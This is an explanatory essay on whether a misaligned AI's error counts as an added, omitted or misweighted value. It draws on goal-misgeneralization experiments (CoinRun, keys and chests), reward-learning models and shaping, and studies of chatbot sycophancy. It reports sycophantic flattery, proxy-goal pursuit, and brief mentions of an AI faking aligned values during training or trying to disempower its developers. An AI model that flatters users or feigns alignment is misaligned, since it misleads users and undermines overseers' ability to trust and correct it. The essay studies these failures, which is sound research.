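# Extra Values and Missing Values in an AI Whose Concepts Differ from Ours

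## What it means for an AI to have an extra value or to lack one

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues different goals from the ones people meant it to have. Writers on AI safety tend to describe this difference in one of two ways. Sometimes they imagine an AI with an extra value, which cares about something no human cares about, such as the number of paperclips in the universe. At other times they imagine an AI that lacks a value, which cares about nearly everything humans do but is indifferent to, say, variety. People who argue about the dangers of AI often rely on this contrast without stating it exactly. Stating it exactly requires some vocabulary, mostly from economics and decision theory.

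### Utility functions, features and weights

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Suppose a couple prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 90, 50 and 10. The gaps between the numbers matter only when the couple has to decide whether to gamble, for instance by turning down B for a chance at A.

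Some preferences can't be represented by such numbers. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts describes an agent that likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. The number for apples would have to be larger than itself. Grace adds that no physical system can maximize a utility function exactly, because the computation is intractable. Humans and AIs approximate it at best, so a utility function is an idealized description of an agent, and it is more accurate the more consistent the agent's choices are.

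The couple presumably has reasons for its ranking. It likes quiet, daylight and a short walk to the station. Each of these is a feature, meaning a property that an outcome can have to a greater or lesser degree and that an agent may care about. The weight of a feature is how much it counts. If the couple scores every flat from 0 to 10 on each feature and gives quiet a weight of 3, daylight 2 and the short walk 1, then

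utility = 3 × quiet + 2 × daylight + 1 × short walk.

In general, U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x), where x is an outcome, the f's are features and the w's are weights. Only the proportions between the weights affect what the agent chooses, so with weights of 6, 4 and 2 it would choose the same flat. The sum is correct only if each feature contributes separately, which is often not the case. Daylight, for example, may be worth little in a flat too noisy to sit in. Listing the combination of daylight and quiet as a further feature usually solves this.

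The basis is the list of features, and there is normally more than one way to draw it up. The couple could list rent and train fares as two features, or the total monthly cost as one. If a pound of rent matters as much to them as a pound of fares, both lists describe the same preferences.

Any list of features depends on the agent's ontology, which is AI researchers' term for the set of concepts an agent uses to represent the world. A cook sorts plants into fruit and vegetables by their taste and the dishes they suit, while a botanist sorts them by anatomy, so that a tomato is a fruit, a carrot is a root, and no single botanical category matches "vegetable". This is a small case of ontology mismatch, in which one agent's concepts do not correspond one to one with another's.

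Finally, a proxy goal is a goal that matched the intended one in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave an everyday example on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. Humans evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat healthily in their ancestral environment. Once people had invented Oreos, the same taste no longer led to a good diet.

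With these terms the two kinds of error are easy to define. Fix a basis and write the human weights and the AI's weights side by side. An added value is a feature that has weight for the AI and none for humans. An omitted value is a feature that has weight for humans and none for the AI. There is also a third possibility, a misweighted value, which has weight for both but in different proportion to the rest. If the couple hands its search to a piece of software, all three might turn up at once:

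| Feature | Couple's weight | Software's weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 3 | 3 | none |
| Daylight | 2 | 6 | misweighted |
| Short walk | 1 | 0 | omitted |
| Age of the building | 0 | 2 | added |

Because only proportions matter, it is partly a matter of convention to say that the software overvalues daylight. Someone who used daylight as the yardstick would say that it undervalues quiet. Extra and missing values don't have this problem, since zero stays zero on any scale. But they still depend on the choice of basis, and their definitions mean nothing until someone has specified one.

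### Where the contrast comes from

The best-known example of a missing value is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which describes a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

A toy calculation shows how a single missing value can change the whole outcome. Suppose a mind fills a long row of days, and its utility is the sum of the days' scores. The best possible day scores 10 and the second best 9.9. The mind will choose the best day every time, because any substitution lowers the total by at least 0.1. Now add 0.2 to the utility for each different kind of day in the row. Replacing one repeat of the best day with the second-best day loses 0.1 and gains 0.2, so the mind makes the swap, and it goes on to include every kind of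 day that scores above 9.8. Yudkowsky expects that a mind with every human concern except this one for variety would produce a future that humans would find worthless.

Yudkowsky does not think that every sufficiently intelligent mind would experience boredom. A maximizer has reason to explore as long as exploring is likely to uncover something better. After that, it has reason to exploit the best thing it has found indefinitely. He considers the human wish for a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution.

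*Value is Fragile* describes two more minds that each lack one value. The first pursues the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The second makes real discoveries but doesn't value subjective experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible. The claim built on these cases is that losing some single values would ruin the future and losing others would not, though people sometimes overstate it.

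Yudkowsky no longer treats the boredom case as a forecast. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call it implausible, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting on its own before they had finished. The case is meant to show that an agent can share most human desires and still bring about a catastrophe.

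Yudkowsky and Soares now worry more about extra values than missing ones. Engineers adjust a modern AI's neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing down its values, and whatever drives happen to produce that behaviour stay in the network. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the fear that strange, inhuman drives will earn high ratings in training but lead to disaster once the system is more powerful or its inputs are less familiar. He thinks this fear has real force but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, they expect the AI to steer toward something that looks pointless to humans, with human extinction as a side effect.

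Sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no nourishment, is a favourite comparison. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of Yudkowsky's views, paraphrases *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as arguing that someone who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans could hardly have predicted that they would like sucralose or ice cream. On this argument, someone who knows how an AI was trained is no better able to predict what it will want later. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies the comparison to outcomes, suggesting that what best satisfies the AI might differ from human flourishing as much as sucralose differs from sugar.

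An AI can gain an extra value when a means turns into an end. For example, an AI that needs information to do well in training might come to want information for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with drives a little like curiosity and a conservationist's concern for nature. Observers might find these drives touching, but once the AI was powerful, it might satisfy its curiosity without any conscious experience and preserve a version of humanity that it had altered to suit its preferences.

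That case involves missing values as well as extra ones. So does the paperclip maximizer, which has one extra value and none of the values humans have. The 2009 case of pure omission is a thought experiment, and a realistic AI with strange drives would probably have both kinds of error.

### How fragile value is

Yudkowsky's examples all concern particular losses, but in 2024 Carlsmith gave a general definition of value fragility. It involves two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after each has reflected. An agent's values on reflection are the consistent set it would endorse after thinking them through under good conditions. Value is fragile if one should expect, by default, that a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be quite low in value by B's. The definition applies whether A's values contain something extra, lack something, or give the same things different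 weights.

Carlsmith separates this claim from a second one, that two agents with slightly different psychologies will have at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Agents with a wide range of psychologies might converge on the same values, even if any agent whose values did differ slightly would create a terrible future by everyone else's standards. Or small differences in psychology might lead to small differences in values after reflection, but do little harm. The conclusion that people should expect to find one another's ideal futures nearly worthless requires both claims. Carlsmith also offers a version that leaves out reflection and compares any two slightly different value systems. This version suits AI errors better, since an AI that fills the universe with paperclips does the same damage whether or not it would have come to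 prefer staples after more thought.

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found, in the essay *An even deeper atheism*, is called extremal Goodhart. It is named after the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. A slightly wrong utility function and the true one mostly agree about which ordinary options are better. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space of options, where this agreement breaks down. The option that scores highest on the wrong function is then no better by the true one than an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

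Grace doubts that the boredom example shows much about small errors. It shows that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which Grace thinks is an odd thing to call fragility. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Leaving out boredom is likewise a mistake a person might make when writing down human values from memory. Grace expects an AI that learns values from a great many examples to make different errors, such as having a slightly different concept of justice or giving a little too much weight to satisfaction relative to joy, and does not see why these should be disastrous.

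Grace calls the distance between human values and the values the AI ends up with d. Limited training data makes d larger. If the AI pretends during training to have the intended values, that also makes d larger, potentially without limit. Otherwise, Grace thinks d may well be very small, and the open question is how small it has to be.

The row of days partly supports Grace. If the weight on variety falls from 0.2 to 0.19, the mind loses only the kinds of day that score between 9.8 and 9.81. If it falls to zero, the mind loses every kind of day but its best. Any weight below 0.1 would have the same effect, so a bad enough misweighting can look just like an omission. Yet 0.2 is small compared with 10, and in that sense the fall to zero is a small change too. How far apart two value systems are depends on how one measures the distance, which depends on the concepts used to describe them.

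### Why the distinction matters

One reason to sort errors into added and omitted values is to judge how bad they are. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI with some human values as though it had all of them at a low weight. An agent can still pursue a low-weight value once its other values are satisfied, but it never pursues a value it lacks. Estimates of the damage vary, but if omissions are worse than additions, developers should look for missing values before they worry about extra ones.

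The choice of repair may also depend on whether the AI has an extra value or lacks one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI what it wants when doing so takes few resources. The proposal works best if that preference is the AI's main departure from the developers' intentions, because once it is satisfied the AI can get on with helping them. If the AI also wants to disempower its developers, satisfying the preference only leaves it freer to try. This remedy applies only to extra values, because when an AI lacks a value there is nothing to satisfy, and someone would have to instil the missing concern.

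Grace and Carlsmith also compare the errors of AIs with the differences among humans. Grace notes that human values are probably a region rather than a point, since people would likely still disagree somewhat after long reflection. An AI whose values fell inside that region might be no worse a guardian of the future than a human stranger. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a machine that simulates a life. They lack values that Yudkowsky says the future would be worthless without. Either such people are as bad as paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards, or their values would change on reflection, or lacking such values is less serious than it looks.

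All of these uses assume that someone can inspect an AI's values and identify what has been added and what is missing. If the AI and humans share a list of features, this only requires checking which features have zero weight. A paperclip maximizer is an easy case because "paperclip" is a human concept, even though the goal is alien. Carlsmith also describes a harder case, an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but diverges from it in certain other cases. Carlsmith argues that such an AI might still be safe, but does not classify the error. The AI could be described as lacking the value of honesty or as having an extra value that humans do not share. It is similarly unclear how to classify the sweet tooth and trained agents with proxy goals. An agent's concepts can also shift as it learns. Carlsmith considers an AI whose concept of lying depends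 on something like Newtonian mechanics and no longer works once the AI starts to think in something like quantum mechanics.

It is unclear whether the distinction between extra and missing values is well defined when two agents use different concepts, or whether it predicts anything. An AI's utility function, beliefs and available options already determine what an ideal maximizer would do, so calling an error an addition or an omission is useful only if the label helps people foresee the damage or choose a repair.

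## Trained agents whose wrong goal fits both descriptions

Computer games are convenient for trying out the two labels because programmers write down a game-playing agent's intended goal as a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, receives this reward for some of the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. The weights it is meant to place on different outcomes are therefore public, but its actual weights have to be inferred, mostly from what it does in situations it did not meet in training.

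### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper's experiments with CoinRun and other games were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

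The goal can be described by weights on two features, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The intended weights are 10 and 0. We can describe the agent's error as an extra value, because it cares about reaching the end of the level, which never earned anything in itself, or as a missing value, because it doesn't care about the coin.

Neither description is enough on its own. If the agent had only lost its concern for the coin, it would have had no goal left to run toward. Langosco and colleagues test for this by comparing how well a path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed set of reflexes. In a small grid world, they gave a path to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The CoinRun agent clearly belongs with the goal-directed paths, so it must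 have gained something. But if it had gained a liking for the end of the level and kept its full concern for the coin, it should have picked up coins close to its route.

It is still unclear whether the coin's weight is zero or just small. The agent hit the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, which suggests a slight pull. The network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates suggest no pull. Across 950 images of the game, they were much higher near the far end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The evidence is also hard to interpret because collecting the coin ends the level. If it also did so in the tests, an agent that valued the coin a little and the far end of the level more would have had reason to avoid the coin.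 A better test would use coins that don't end the level and measure how long a detour the agent makes to collect one.

It is also unclear which extra value the agent gained. "The end of the level" could mean the wall or simply the right-hand side, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, but the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor seems to have learned to value moving right, while the critic learned to value reaching the wall.

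### Keys beyond their use

Keys and chests, another game from the same study, is a maze in which each key opens one chest and is then used up. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. The game displays the agent's inventory in a corner of the screen. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown there, leaving chests unopened.

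The obvious description is that the agent has an added value, a liking for keys. An omitted value is harder to find, since the agent still opens chests. The best candidate is promptness. Rewards count for slightly less the later they arrive, so the designers' goal includes opening chests soon. An agent indifferent to delay would lose nothing by collecting spare keys, but it would also gain nothing, so we would expect it to wander aimlessly. This agent headed for the keys, so the added value explains its behaviour better.

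A third possible explanation is that the agent has the right values and cares only about chests, but acts as though they were always plentiful, as they were in training. A maze with keys and no chests would help to distinguish this from valuing keys for themselves, because an agent that wants keys only to open chests has no reason to fetch one there.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built their own version of the game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training maze and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. They call the proxy goal difficult to define but suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. Dividing by η gives a chest a weight of 1 and a key a weight of (1 − η)/η. When η is 0.9, a key is worth a ninth of a chest, so the agent has an added value but no omitted one.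 As η falls towards 0, chests count for less relative to keys, until the agent has an omitted value as well.

Hoarding doesn't show where η lies, because a very small liking for keys is enough to produce it. In this version of the game, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a thousandth. A 20-step detour that delays three chests therefore loses about 0.06 of a chest's value, and is worthwhile for any agent that values a key more than that. The maze also ends once the agent has opened as many chests as it can, so an agent with any interest in keys does well to collect them first.

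Later studies also tested what share of training levels must separate the two goals to prevent such errors. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10% for keys and chests, and about 1% for a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish. They also proved that a small share may not be enough. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops when the average score is within ε of the best possible. If the two goals disagree in at most a share ε of the levels, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can still meet that standard.

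Their remedy is a second program that looks for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score and uses those levels more often in training. It usually worked at proportions where ordinary training failed, although one version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, where its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. Nobody has to label the error, because a level with the cheese away from the dish teaches the mouse both that the cheese matters and that the dish doesn't.

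### Colours and shapes

In another of the 2021 mazes, the agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent made no error if the designers wanted yellow things, but if they wanted lines, this looks like an omitted value, because the agent kept the target's color and dropped its shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, took this kind of test much further and estimated the weights. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and gave most of them a second round of training on a different object. They then showed each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were largely consistent, though nothing in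 training required consistency on unfamiliar pairs. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted which object was reached first more often in about 90% of the rest.

A sum of one weight for colour and one for shape works nearly as well as a separate score for every object, achieving about 88% of its improvement over random guessing by the study's measure of error. These agents therefore come close to fitting the weighted sums of features used to define added and omitted values.

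Some errors are easy to label once we know how much weight an agent gives each feature. One agent was trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour. It learned to like crosses but kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds. Relative to the second goal, these preferences are extra values left over from earlier training. When the two goals share a feature, such as a colour, the error is closer to a missing value. The second round of training mostly strengthens the weight on that colour, and the new shape gets much less weight than it would have without the first round.

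Other errors could be either an extra value or a missing distinction. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to their data, training on solid diamonds also raises the value of solid circles, a shape that no agent encountered in training. If the network represents diamonds and circles as separate features, the value it places on circles is an added one. But the network may barely distinguish the two shapes, in which case it has one value, as it should, and lacks a distinction that humans draw.

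The study used one type of network in one kind of maze, with one training run for each agent, so the weight its agents gave to each feature may not carry over to other setups. Its agents favoured shape over colour, for example, whereas the 2021 agent followed colour.

### Means that become ends

The key hoarder treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen in reward learning, where a program infers the reward from people's choices. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. An assistant that wrongly concludes she enjoys them will serve more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

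Their model has three states:

- At the start, the agent earns 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.
- At the halfway point, it earns −1 per step and can either stay or move on.
- At the goal, it earns a large reward M and then returns to the start.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them at the start, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that stays at the halfway point forever averages −1 per step, which is the lowest average any behaviour can get.

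Suppose the inferred reward is correct except at the halfway point, where it is +1 instead of −1. By the inferred reward, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the halfway point earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. The same happens if the inferred reward for the halfway point is anything above about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

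Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of scale or an added constant,

inferred reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where the value of a state is the reward that a person can expect from there onwards, compared with the average, if the agent acts as well as possible. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example, a β of about 0.06 suffices. For small ε the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it shrinks towards zero as the reward for the goal grows and the wait at the start gets longer.

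Common methods of reward learning can err much more than that. They assume that people compare two short episodes by the reward collected so far. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and the program is given unlimited comparisons of single steps, it infers the value function itself, which corresponds to a β of 1. Marklund and colleagues see a similar confusion in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

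The agent's error can be described as adopting a new end or as failing to see that something is only a means. If we list just the three states, the error is strictly a misweighted value, because humans give the halfway point a weight of −1 and the agent gives it a positive weight. If we list the cost of being halfway separately from the progress it represents, the error is an added value, because humans give no weight to progress for its own sake. The error can also be a missing value, because people approve of being halfway on the condition that one goes on to the goal, and the agent lacks this condition.

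The omission explains well how the learning went wrong, because the program lost the condition when it turned choices into rewards. It describes the finished agent less well. The agent in the model has full information about how the states connect and still stays halfway, so more information would not help. An agent that had only misjudged what leads to the goal would move on once it had that information, so by this test the agent in the model has a new end.

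### Rewards that leave no trace in behaviour

Rewarding a means is not always harmful, and engineers often do it on purpose. An agent rewarded only at the end learns slowly, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Marklund and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with a way to do this without changing how the agent ranks its policies (its possible rules for choosing actions).

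The method assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so it gains points by moving to a state with higher potential and loses the same number by moving back. Suppose the potentials are 0 at the start, 10 at the halfway point and 15 at the goal. The table compares this bonus with a flat bonus of 2 for every step spent at the halfway point.

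| Move | True reward | With flat bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 0 | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Halfway to goal | −1 | 1 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Goal to start | 20 | 20 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Full round | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| Each step of staying halfway | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The flat bonus makes it best to stay halfway forever. The potential-based bonus leaves the worth of a full round at 19 and the cost of staying at 1 per step, so going round is still best. This is because the potentials in between cancel:

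[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's total bonus can't exceed 15, the gap between the highest and lowest potential, however long it runs, so the bonus doesn't affect the long-run average reward. If the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ, the bonus should be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an endless future, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

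If we count values step by step, an agent with the shaped rewards has an added value, because it gets 10 for arriving halfway and humans attach no worth to that. Yet if this agent and one with the true rewards both plan perfectly, they rank all their options the same way, and they would still do so if someone rearranged the connections between the states. Watching their behavior would therefore never reveal which was which. The added value also disappears if we count values over whole histories instead of single steps, because the bonuses cancel.

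Real agents don't plan perfectly, so their behavior can reveal which of the two rewards they are pursuing. Shaping is useful because it changes how fast an agent learns. An agent that looked only one step ahead would also act differently under the two rewards, since leaving the start would seem to bring 10 under one and nothing under the other. Marklund and colleagues describe a related result by Knox and colleagues (2024), who studied a reward that is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. This reward preserves the best policy, although it doesn't specify any ends. But when the researchers learned an approximation of it from data, agents trained on that approximation did poorly.

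### Flattery

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) defines it as the tendency to "flatter and validate rather than inform". We can describe sycophancy either as an extra value, the desire for approval, or as a missing one, concern for truth.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured flattery in 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers by asking them for advice on personal matters and counting how often they explicitly endorsed what the user had done. The models endorsed users' actions too often, even when a crowd of internet readers had already judged the user to be in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites measurements in which models affirmed users' actions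 49–51% more often than humans did.

Some findings favour a desire for approval over mere indifference to truth. An indifferent model would make mistakes in every direction, but these mistakes favour the user. Some models side with whichever party to a quarrel is asking, so they can tell both opponents that they are right. Sycophancy also increases when the user puts a claim in the first person, according to work cited in *SWAY* (2026). This phrasing makes disagreement more personal without making the claim any more or less true. Training could well have instilled a desire for approval, since human raters often preferred flattering answers to truthful corrections in an analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2024), summarized in *Sweet Talkers* (2026).

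Other findings are harder to interpret. *Sweet Talkers* also cites a result that asking only "Are you sure?" can make models change their answer 46% of the time. The question contains no opinion to agree with. The model may care little about the truth, or it may reasonably take the question as a sign that it made a mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by using only questions whose answers the model demonstrably knows. The model has to answer correctly twice, the second time with the options swapped, before the researchers try to change its answer by stating a wrong opinion.

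In the same screening, these models answer correctly as long as nobody disagrees, so truth isn't strictly an omitted value for them. Approval isn't strictly an added value either, since people also affirm one another and most would want a chatbot to be considerate. Sycophancy is therefore a misweighting, and as with daylight and quiet in the flat-hunting software, only the ratio between the two weights matters. When the model must choose between pleasing the user and being accurate, "it gives approval too much weight" and "it gives truth too little weight" describe the same behaviour.

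A third feature can show whether a model's weight on truth is low or its weight on approval is high. Suppose the model also gives some weight to brevity. If it gives up accuracy to save a few words as readily as it does to please a user, its weight on truth is low compared with everything else. If it uses all the space it needs to be accurate and gives up accuracy only when a user disagrees, its weight on approval is high.

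An episode from 2025 shows how closely the two descriptions can be connected. That April, OpenAI released a model update that turned out to be too sycophantic. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that the changes together had "weakened the influence" of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Adding a reward reduces the old rewards' share of the total even if their weights stay the same. For instance, if the old rewards had a total weight of 1 and the new one had a weight of 0.25, the old rewards' share would fall to 80%.

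### Which cases further tests could settle

Langosco and colleagues, drawing on Amin and Singh (2016), give two reasons why an agent's behaviour can fail to reveal its reward. Two rewards may lead to different behaviour only in situations where nobody has yet observed the agent, or they may lead to the same behaviour everywhere, as when one is double the other.

More tests can help where observations are missing. Coins that don't end the level would show whether the CoinRun agent values coins at all, and mazes without chests would show whether the hoarder values keys for their own sake. Comparisons with a third feature, such as brevity, would show which of a flatterer's weights is wrong. Each test rules out some candidates and leaves others. Before the experiment with the permeable wall, "go right" and "go to the wall" explained the CoinRun agent's behavior equally well, and there may be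 other explanations that nobody has thought to distinguish. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that an agent may pursue the wrong goal in new situations if its training environment was ambiguous between goals.

A perfect planner with potential-based bonuses makes the same choices as one without them, so evidence of the bonuses would have to come from how the agent learned or from inside its network. A flatterer's choices also cannot show whether it overvalues approval or undervalues truth if those are the only two features on the list. With the diamonds and circles, even a complete record of the agent's choices would not settle whether it has an extra liking or lacks a distinction, because that depends on whether the list of features has one entry for both shapes or one for each.

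## How the verdict changes with the list of values

The agent that likes both diamonds and circles has an extra liking under one list of features and lacks a distinction under another. This case depends on whether a network can tell two shapes apart, but the label can change just as easily for an AI that draws every distinction humans draw. A small invented example shows how, using only standard algebra.

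### One pair of agents and four lists

Let W be the amount of real wellbeing in an outcome and F the amount of faked wellbeing, such as cheerful survey answers from people who are afraid to complain. Humans value W. The AI learned its values from survey results, which don't separate the two, so it values the total, T = W + F. Suppose the AI can bring about either an outcome where W is 6 and F is 0, or one where both are 4. Humans prefer the first, since W is 6 rather than 4, and the AI prefers the second, since T is 8 rather than 6.

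The table gives both agents' weights on four different lists.

| Features | Human weights | AI's weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and F | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | added value |
| T and F | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 | omitted value |
| T and W | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | one of each |
| W − F/2 and F/2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 | misweighted value |

On the first list, the AI gives weight to faked wellbeing and humans give it none, so the AI has an added value.

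The second list uses the fact that W = T − F. Humans value apparent wellbeing (T) minus whatever part of it is fake (F), while the AI values all of T, so the AI lacks an objection to fakery. This is a natural way to put it, since someone who works with the survey results sees T every day and might well say that the AI wants people to seem well and doesn't mind if they fake it.

On the third list, the AI cares only about the total and humans care only about the real part, so the AI has one extra value, the total, and one missing value, the real part.

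The fourth list contains the features W − F/2 and F/2. Humans value W, which equals (W − F/2) + F/2, so their weights are 1 and 1. The AI values W + F, which equals (W − F/2) + 3(F/2), so its weights are 1 and 3. Both agents value both features, but in different proportions. In the second outcome, where W and F are both 4, each feature equals 2. The total is 2 + 2 = 4 for humans and 2 + 6 = 8 for the AI, the same as before.

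Each outcome has the same utility on every list. An agent's choices depend only on its utilities, so nothing the AI does could show that any one list is right.

### Working back from the verdict

The fourth list looks like a trick, and the trick works for any verdict. Suppose someone wants the AI to come out as merely misweighted, with human weights of 1 and 1 and AI weights of 1 and 3. Call the unknown features P and Q. They have to satisfy two equations:

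P + Q = W

P + 3Q = W + F

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2Q = F, so Q is F/2 and P is W − F/2. Other target weights give other equations, which have a solution as long as the two sets of weights are not proportional.

If the old features form a column f and the new ones are g = Mf, where M is an invertible matrix, then anyone who knows the new features can work out the old ones. A row of weights w on the old list becomes wM⁻¹ on the new one. By a standard result in linear algebra, for any two pairs of weight vectors in which the vectors within each pair are not proportional, some M carries the first pair to the second. This holds for two or more features.

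On a suitable list of values, even the paperclip maximizer counts as misweighted. Let W be wellbeing again and C the number of paperclips, and take the features (3W − C)/2 and (C − W)/2. Their sum is W, and the first plus three times the second is C. So the human's weights are again 1 and 1, and the paperclip maximizer's are 1 and 3, although the human wants only wellbeing and the maximizer wants only paperclips.

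The choice of list also affects how large an error looks. With the features W − 100F and 100F, the human weights are 1 and 1, and the weights of the AI that values T are 1 and 1.01. The error looked as large as the whole of human value on the first list, but on this one it looks like one percent. Grace asks how small the distance between human and AI values has to be, and if that distance is a difference between weights, the answer depends on the list. The error itself is the same on both lists, because 100F varies a hundred times as much as F.

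Changing the list of values never changes whether two weight vectors are proportional. Whether the AI's values differ from human values therefore doesn't depend on the list, though the kind of difference does.

Engineers who write rewards have to settle on a list of values, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a way to make one. Designers start with a plain description of a task, such as driving somewhere, and ask why each objective matters until they reach more fundamental ones. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time. They then choose measurable stand-ins, such as the length of the trip in seconds, and use a map of causes and effects to find the cheapest set that covers everything they care about. A variable needs no entry of its own if the list already covers all its causes.

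Shi and Knox fit the weights only after the list is set, by asking a person to choose between pairs of made-up trips. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. Doubling all the weights changes nothing, so they look only for the direction of the weight vector. The person's choices determine the weights, but the list comes from the designers' reasons and from what things cost to measure. Two teams with different sensors could produce different lists for the same preferences, and might then give the same fault in a car different names.

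The argument so far assumes that an error counts as added or omitted only relative to a list, which is true by definition, and that no list is better than the rest, which is open to dispute. Most people would say that W − F/2 is a worse concept than W, but it is harder to say why. Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when David Miller used an example about the weather to show that the number of mistakes in a theory depends on the language it is written in.

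### A test without a list

Another response is to define the two errors without mentioning features. Under the indifference test, the AI has an added value if some change in the world matters to the AI but leaves humans indifferent. It has an omitted value if some change matters to humans but leaves the AI indifferent. Both definitions refer only to outcomes and preferences, so changing the list cannot affect the result.

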